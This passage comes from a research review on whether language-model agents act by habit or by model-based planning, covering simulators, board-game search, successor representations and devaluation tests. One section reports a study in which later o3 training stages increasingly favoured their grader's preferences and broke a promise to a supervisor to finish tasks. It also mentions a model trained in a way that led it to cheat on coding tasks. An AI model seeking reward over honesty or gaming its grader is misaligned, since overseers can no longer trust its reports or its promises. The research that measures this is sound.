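Optional access to the simulator lowered the average success of six models, left one unchanged and slightly helped the two GPT-5 models. The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 5 percent, but Llama-4-Maverick's average fell by eight points. That model used the simulator in nearly every episode, so reluctance to use it can't explain the drop. In the one clear success, GPT-5 crossed the frozen lake 77 percent of the time without the simulator, 89 percent with optional access and 91 percent when it had to use it. The researchers ran each episode only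 once per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

The abstract also reports that some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1 percent of cases. That figure comes from a separate set of questions about images, where the simulator was the video generator Wan2.1. Five of the nine models used it on fewer than 1 percent of the questions, and GPT-5 never used it. This is weak evidence that models neglect useful predictions, because requiring them to use the video generator did not raise any model's average accuracy.

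Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15 percent of predicted sequences. To find out how, they had GPT-4o compare episodes with and without the simulator and classify the reasons for any difference. Its main reason matched the one people chose in 82 percent of 60 cases. In the agent tasks, models often repeated the same actions, kept replanning without making progress, or misread the simulator's output. They also tended to simulate one plan to confirm it instead of simulating several and comparing them.

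The results with required simulation are harder to interpret because some of the drop in success may come from lost turns instead of poor use of the predictions. An episode could last at most 15 turns, and simulations appear to count towards that limit. GPT-4o-mini made 12.3 simulator calls per episode in this condition, which would leave fewer than three turns for real actions. Qian and colleagues say that the number of steps did not differ meaningfully between conditions, but in their figures, episodes were longer for all nine models when simulation was required.

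Even so, the agent tasks are good evidence that an accurate world model isn't enough for model-based control. GPT-5 was the best of the nine models at Sokoban with the optional simulator, but solved only 14 percent of the puzzles. A simple search program with a copy of the same puzzles could try sequences of pushes until one worked, though it would need many more simulated moves than 15 turns allow. In Tree of Thoughts, the code makes the system consider several options and keep those with the best ratings. Qian and colleagues' agents had to decide which options to simulate and how the results should affect the choice, and an instruction to use the simulator did not make them compare options.

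Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should simulate several possibilities and pick among them, but they did not test this. A direct test would compare two systems with the same simulator and the same number of turns. In one, the model would control the simulator, and in the other, code would run the simulator on each of the model's proposals and select the best result.

Kumar and colleagues argue that agents also need to know what they are uncertain about. A driver changing lanes might imagine a safe manoeuvre because the imagined blind spot is empty, but it would be more useful to know that nobody has checked the real one. The researchers gave agents in three text games a tool that answered questions such as where an object might be, with a probability for each place. Combining this tool with a check on whether actions were valid improved every agent they tested.

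In one household task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg that was in the garbage can. With only the check on actions, it searched cupboards and drawers until it ran out of moves. With the new tool, it received a list of possible places, searched them and found the egg. But the researchers had built the tool by hand, using the game's rules about where an egg can be, so part of the benefit came from extra information. The benefit was smaller when they removed the estimates for unseen objects and kept only a record of past observations. The agents could use information about the world when it pointed directly to a place to look, which is easier than working out what to simulate.

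### External and internal search in board games

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) studied both a search that code controls and a search that the model writes. They trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text descriptions of positions from chess, Chess960 (which varies the starting position), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position and a move, the network writes the next position. It also lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each, so it can serve as world model, policy and value function. The chess estimates in the training data came from Stockfish, so the network had already learned from another program's search.

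In external search, the network replaces the game engine that Monte Carlo tree search would normally consult. The code starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not explored. It then asks the network to describe and evaluate that position, and updates the average values of the moves that led there. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT, which commonly has the form

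Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability that the policy gives it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and the position has had ten visits. A move with a value of 0.55, a policy probability of 0.6 and nine visits scores 0.74. A move with a value of 0.50, a policy probability of 0.3 and one visit scores 0.97, so the code has the network evaluate the second move next, even though its value is lower.

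The code also protects the search from some of the network's mistakes by giving any position written in the wrong format a value of minus infinity, so the search avoids it. This would not catch a correctly formatted position with a piece on the wrong square, but Schultz and colleagues report that such hallucinations were rare. External search reached grandmaster level in chess while considering about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, compared with about 10,000 simulations for AlphaZero.

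For internal search, Schultz and colleagues converted search trees into text and trained the network to write them out. The trees used the minimax rule, which works backwards from the last positions in the tree and assumes that each player chooses their best move. The trees extended up to three moves beyond the network's ordinary evaluation and followed two to five moves at each position. After training, the network could write out positions, evaluate them and work back to choose a first move in a single response. In one chess position, its ordinary evaluation favored a move to d6, but its written search found the only winning move, a capture on g6.

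Internal search became stronger when the researchers allowed a larger search, as we would expect if the written tree contributes to the choice. In that case, the network does its own planning, though it learned the procedure by copying a search program.

### Training search results back into the network

Developers can use a search's results to train a network either to search internally or to produce only the search's final choices. To do the second, they could train a model to reproduce successful Tree of Thoughts solutions. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might then immediately write 13 − 9, 10 − 4 and 4 × 6, without listing or rating alternatives. This is amortized optimization, and it could replace dozens of calls to the model with one short response.

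Changing the target to 10 would show whether the system had only become faster. Tree of Thoughts could rate the same positions against the new target and finish with 4 + 6. The new model might still write 4 × 6, because every solution it learned from ended in 24. In that case it would have become faster but lost some of its model-based control. As in the sign example, training on many stated targets might avoid this.

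Kumar and colleagues classify a policy as model-free control if it uses a world model only in training, and as model-based control if it can also use one when it acts. This distinction describes how a system's parts connect, but not what the trained network computes. The Leela network, for instance, learned from search results and still looks ahead within a forward pass.

Training a network on whole searches preserves more of the original control, because the system still predicts positions and compares them when it acts. But both of Schultz and colleagues' methods use stored values to judge the positions where the search stops. If being checkmated became the way to win, as in the earlier example, a programmer could change how external search scores a finished game. Most searches would still stop long before checkmate and use values the network learned for ordinary chess, so the system would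 use model-based control only for the next few moves and rely on habit for the rest of the game. Pinductor's planner has less of this problem because its rewards come from code that a programmer can edit.

Developers can also keep using search after they train the network on its results. The trained network proposes better moves and evaluates them more accurately, so the next search can achieve more with the same number of simulations. Training improves these components of the planner but does not make search redundant. AlphaZero and Leela still play better with search than without it.

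In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) feed search back into the network in a different way, training it on the results of games it played while looking one move ahead. Their agent uses a single language model with four billion parameters. It predicts in words what each available action would do, rates the situation, and picks the action with the best predicted result. Between games, it writes down the rules it has inferred and advice on strategy. GRPO then trains the weights, with a reward only for winning.

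The agent's success rate reached 54 percent in Minesweeper, 84 percent in Sokoban and 97 percent in Frozen Lake. An untrained version given the true rules won only 26 percent of Minesweeper games, but this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the inferred rules from that of training. A version that never wrote down any rules barely improved at Minesweeper, which is better evidence and suggests that the rules matter. They could still help as direct advice on what to do instead of through the agent's predictions. Because GRPO rewards everything the model wrote in a winning game, it could also strengthen particular moves until they no longer depend on those predictions. Editing a prediction before and after training, as in the proposed mail-server test, would show whether the moves had stopped depending on it.

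## Whether the distinction still sorts these systems

The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* uses one network to propose moves, predict their results and rate them. Systems like this suggest an argument for dropping the distinction between habitual and model-based control, at least for language models. The distinction presupposes that an agent has one component that stores responses and a separate one that predicts outcomes. A transformer lacks these separate components, because the same weights act as policy, simulator and evaluator. The classification also depends on whether we examine the training algorithm, the network or the whole system, since a model-free algorithm can train a network that plans, and a scaffold can add search to a network that does not plan on its own. On this argument, it is a mistake to ask whether a language model system is habitual or model-based, because the question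 has no single answer.

The point about single verdicts is right. The claims about components are weaker than they look.

### Control without separable components

Psychologists ran outcome devaluation tests on rats without knowing which parts of the brain did what. Under the behavioral definition, an action is goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value or when the action no longer leads to that outcome. This definition applies equally well to an agent with no separable parts.

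*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) used a similar approach. Each prompt contained a decisive field, such as a reason, a memory or a veto, and the model had to choose one of six actions. Jia fixed the correct action in advance and hid it from the model. Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8 percent of the time, but only 3.7 percent of the time when Jia removed only that field. Jia makes no claim about the mechanism inside the model.

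A behavioral definition can mistake copying for model-based control, though. In another of Jia's experiments, two models that received only the decisive field chose correctly every time, but at most 20.8 percent of the time when that field was missing or came from another event. The field contained the code for the correct action, so the models only had to copy it. A changed choice is evidence of model-based control only if the experimenter changes an outcome's value or an action's consequence and leaves the model to work out what to do.

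A large enough table of stored responses could still pass the test, so the definition should also cover changes inside the system. If a choice depends on a prediction, altering the prediction should alter the choice, and a table of responses has no prediction to alter. The experimenter has to find the prediction, but it can be a sentence in a reasoning trace or a pattern of activations, and doesn't have to be a separate component.

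We may be able to find such patterns even when the weights are shared. A chess engine's search and evaluation run on the same processor, and we can still tell them apart. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found comparable separation in 11 open models. They told each model, for example, that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol. The models represented names separately from places in the family. By replacing a small set of stored values, the researchers could make a model answer that Beth's mother was Daisy while still answering that Alice's daughter was Beth.

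That experiment concerned answers to questions, not choices of action. In Sokoban and chess networks, however, experimenters have changed the move a network chooses by altering its representation of a later move. Nobody has found a pathway for habits in a large language model that is separate from the machinery for predicting outcomes. The argument from missing components therefore counts against tests that need such a pathway, but not against the distinction itself.

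Because the classification depends on the level, we should name the level. In Balleine's experiment, the same rat pressed a lever out of habit and pulled a chain only when it was hungry, and researchers did not conclude from this that the distinction fails for rats. But "this model is habitual" has no definite meaning until we specify which choice we mean, at which level, and which change the choice fails to follow.

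### An agent in between

Another complaint is that two categories are too few. The successor representation, which Llama's features resembled on a random walk, belongs to an agent that is neither purely model-free nor a planner. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe it as a compilation of the transition table:

M = T + γT² + γ²T³ + …

T holds the probability of each next state under the agent's current policy, T² holds the probabilities two steps ahead, and so on. Each entry in M is therefore a total of expected visits. If the agent keeps a separate list of expected visits for each action, it can calculate

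Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′) R(s′)

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that it might visit. This takes about as little computation as looking up a stored value.

In the two-lever example, the agent's list for lever L contains one visit to food, and its list for R contains one visit to juice. When the food becomes worthless, the agent computes 0 for L and 0.6 for R, and switches to R. If the food keeps its value but the levers' outcomes are swapped, L's list still contains food, so the agent computes 1 for L and keeps pressing it. With a learning rate of 0.1, one press changes L's list to 0.9 visits to food and 0.1 to juice, which is worth 0.96, the same value the Q-learner's stored estimate would fall to.

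With only one step per trial, the successor agent's lists hold the same numbers as a transition table, and the agent fails only because it corrects them through its own presses and not by watching someone else. The difference is deeper in a longer task. Suppose the left lever opens a corridor with food at the end, and the right lever opens one with juice. The experimenter swaps the food and juice, then places the agent in each corridor. A planner corrects two entries in its map and can work out the new value of each lever. The successor agent corrects its lists for the corridors, but its list for the left lever still contains food because that list is a total over the whole old route.

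It can also fail a devaluation test, because M depends on the old policy. Suppose L opens a room with food worth 1 and nuts worth 0.8, and the agent has always taken the food, so its list for L contains no nuts. If the food becomes worthless, the agent computes a value of 0 for L and chooses R for juice worth 0.6, while a planner would press L and take the nuts.

People fall somewhere between these agents. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes an experiment by Ida Momennejad and colleagues in which some participants learned that the final rewards had changed and others learned that the middle states now led to different endings. People adapted significantly better to new rewards, but they partly adapted to new transitions too. A successor agent that tracks its own uncertainty also partly adapts to new transitions, so this result doesn't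 prove planning.

Among the language model findings, Llama's random walk result is the closest match. From about block 20 of 80, Demircan and colleagues could also decode which nodes connected one cluster of the graph to another. Predicting the next node doesn't require this information, but it would help an agent plan a longer route. For choices rather than predictions, the small network that Wang and colleagues trained on a fixed graph is a better match. Its stored table of reachable targets lets it head for a new target, but the table would be wrong after a connection closed.

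Qin and colleagues found evidence against this kind of storage. They compared two prompts that both say Carol is Beth's daughter. In the "daughter" prompt, Beth is Alice's daughter, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In the "mother" prompt, Beth is Alice's mother, so Carol is Alice's sister. They copied the activations for the statement about Carol from the "mother" prompt into the "daughter" prompt. If those activations had stored Carol's position relative to the whole family, the model should have treated her as Alice's sister. It mostly treated her as Alice's granddaughter, so it seems to have stored individual links and combined them when asked, much as a planner does. There were exceptions, mainly in family trees, and the researchers don't know why.

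Fang and Rajan's grid network, their example of "neither", differs from the other systems in which changes it can handle. It could head for a reward in a new place, but it might fail if a wall were added. Describing the network this way is more useful than giving it a third label.

### Five changes to make

The distinction is therefore more useful as a set of tests than as a way to classify whole systems. An experimenter can change an outcome's value in the prompt or only through training, change what an action leads to, allow more computation, or disable a prediction. For each level, the table shows what it would mean if the choice adapted, improved with more computation, or changed when the prediction was disabled.

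| Change | Training algorithm | Single forward pass | Generated text | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome's worth, in the prompt | Nothing, because no update runs | The pass uses the stated worth, or has a stored response to such news | The written comparison uses the stated worth | The search code or its rating prompt uses the stated worth |
| Outcome's worth, only in training | The updates revised the action by simulating its outcome | The weights store the outcome's worth separately from the action's value | The model recalls the new worth and reasons from it | The part that rates outcomes has learned the new worth |
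| What an action leads to | The algorithm corrected its simulator and retrained the policy on it | The pass uses separate transitions instead of totals over old routes | The model revises its written prediction and follows it | The search uses the corrected simulator |
| More computation | Extra simulated practice improves the policy without new experience | Extra steps extend an internal calculation | Longer reasoning finds better options | A larger search finds better options |
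| Prediction disabled | Training depended on correct predictions | The choice depends on an internal prediction | The choice depends on a written prediction | The choice depends on the simulator's output |

An experimenter can separate the levels by first requiring an immediate answer, then allowing written reasoning, and then adding the scaffold. If the choice adapts only once the scaffold is added, the scaffold supplied what the earlier stages lacked. The training algorithm has to be classified separately, because a network can adapt after an update that didn't involve simulating the action. In that case the network generalized, and the algorithm may still be model-free.

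Negative results need more careful interpretation. If a model still presses L while knowing that the food is worthless and that L produces it, its choice is habitual with respect to the food's loss of value. If it never learned that L produces food, it lacks knowledge instead. A planner that has already found the best action gains nothing from extra time, so a lack of improvement doesn't rule out planning. Disabling a prediction may also have no effect because the model works it out again, as in the delivery example.

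The tests are most informative in combination. An agent that adapts when outcomes change in value but not when routes change looks like a successor agent, whereas one that adapts to both and improves with more time is probably planning. Parts of the table already have some results. The Sokoban network improved its plans when it waited, and when Che and colleagues trained a model to predict mismatched targets, most of the gains remained even though the content was incorrect. Nobody seems to have run all five tests on one language model.

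### Changing what o3 believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came close to changing an outcome's worth through training alone. They fine-tuned copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on invented articles and memos about what its automated grader rewards. The documents never described how a model behaves, so the copies had no described behavior to imitate. The researchers avoided putting the claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them, or recognize a test and do whatever it thought the evaluator wanted.

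A model that follows the grader's preference might only be trying to help users, if it assumes that users want the same thing. The documents therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences, and a second copy of the model learned the reverse. For a feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, the score is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other doesn't) − logit R(other wants f, grader doesn't)

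R is the share of outputs with the feature, and logit p is ln[p/(1 − p)]. A positive score means the model's outputs agree with the grader.

The researchers tested four stages of a reinforcement tuning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more often with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which was included as a control. Choices between the other three changed much less, so the shift toward the grader wasn't just a result of later stages learning the documents better.

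In another version, about honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed to finish a task. The table shows how often the model broke that promise.

| Stage of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Extensive training makes a rat's action less sensitive to the worth of its outcome, but here more training made the choice more sensitive to what the model believed would earn a reward. A stored value couldn't explain the late model's shift, because fine-tuning never rewarded it for keeping or breaking a promise. This is good evidence that reinforcement tuning can produce something other than a collection of habits.

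This result is weaker evidence of planning. "Do what the grader prefers" could be a habitual rule that takes the grader's preference as input without predicting anything. One trace from the late stage does look like planning, because the model predicted that the unit tests would fail if it was honest and then broke its promise. But the researchers picked this trace as an illustration, and they didn't edit the prediction to see whether the action changed. It is also unclear whether the documents changed the value of an outcome or which action leads to it. They changed its value if the outcome is a finished task, but they changed which action leads to it if the outcome is the grader's approval.

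Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it usually identified the right authority. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader on three of the four tests. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks. On one coding feature, this version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The o3 trend comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The researchers also had to refine their documents extensively to get reliable results, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

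### Prizes that don't motivate and a key that opens nothing

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the prompt to change the value of an outcome. They had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups, and fitted a ranking that predicted an average of 94 percent of each model's other choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

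Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models could do better work. When told directly to try hard, they produced the preferred entry 76.8 percent of the time, and the effect was reliable in 25 combinations.

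So a model can rank outcomes consistently without using the ranking to decide how well to write. This resembles a habit, since the quality of the writing didn't change with its supposed consequence. But the models may have treated the sponsor as fictional or the prize as irrelevant to the assignment. The promise also sometimes affected the writing. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the entry to one written without a sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time. That could reflect a choice based on consequences or a trained reluctance to help with anything harmful.

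An action can also persist after it loses its use. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B moved through small mazes in which a key sometimes opened a door on the way to the goal. The model solved every maze that had the door. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves went toward the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of them containing a key, the model collected the key in 67 percent of runs.

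This looks like a habit of collecting keys even when they have no use, perhaps learned from text about games. The habit is weak, though, because the model chose the best move 97 percent of the time in the maze without a door. When two routes are equally long, taking the one with the key also adds no steps. The experiment wasn't a devaluation test in the usual sense, because the researchers hadn't first trained the model to collect keys for a reward. The prompt explained what the key symbol meant, so the model could reasonably have guessed that the key mattered. A better test would train the model on mazes with doors, either briefly or at length, and then remove the doors.

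### Continuing the text as a person would

The experiment that Schulz and Scheuber designed has that structure. Its purpose is to compare two accounts of compulsive behavior, which make different predictions:

| Account | When the agent ignores the lost worth | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | After silencing the path from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess habit | Only after long training | Intact | The agent becomes sensitive again |
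| Weak goal-directed control | After brief and long training alike | Impaired | The agent stays insensitive |

The knowledge test helps to distinguish a habit from ignorance. The argument about separable components is convincing when applied to silencing, so altering the predicted outcome may be more practical.

Schulz and Scheuber worry mainly that a model told that an outcome is worthless may only continue the text as a person would. To address this, they propose having models from other developers read the same material before the experiment and predict the result. If those models predict it correctly, the experiment can't distinguish the claimed process from a continuation of text. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after a relaxation exercise. Three outside models predicted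 the direction and size of both changes.

The same worry applies to failures. Text about habits describes people who carry on after an outcome has lost its value, so a model that keeps pressing could be imitating that text. For a trained agent, Schulz and Scheuber propose comparing it with the copy that only reads its training history. If the copy also keeps pressing, the experiment can't show that training created a habit. If the copy stops, and it can use such descriptions in other tasks, then training added something that the description alone didn't.

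How an agent learns something can matter even when its behavior looks the same. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks, by watching someone else receive them, or by being told about them. All three groups reacted to the face when they could consciously see it. When it appeared too briefly for that, the first two groups still reacted, but the people who had only been told about the shocks did not. Similarly, a language model that is told an outcome has lost its value might make the same choice as one that learned this through training, but by different means.

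But Schulz and Scheuber want evidence about a human psychiatric process. For finding out how a model chooses, continuing the text as a person would may itself involve model-based control. If the person in the text would plan, a model may have to work out the plan to predict what the person does. The worry about imitation is serious for familiar cases such as spoiled food, but less so when the right action depends on facts invented for the test.

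Suppose a prompt randomly connects six levers to six kinds of token and ranks the tokens by value. There are 720 ways to connect them and 720 rankings, or 518,400 combinations. The experimenter then declares the best token worthless. The model might abandon its old lever just by following a familiar story about disappointment, but it couldn't work out from that story which of the other five to press. To choose reliably, it has to combine the new values with the connections in the prompt.

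A forecasting model could solve the same puzzle and predict the right lever, so the forecast would no longer help. The experimenter could instead change one connection after the model has read the rest, or alter the model's internal or written prediction of what a lever produces. If the model then switched to the lever that the altered prediction implied, its choice would depend on that prediction, even if it was also continuing the text as a person would.
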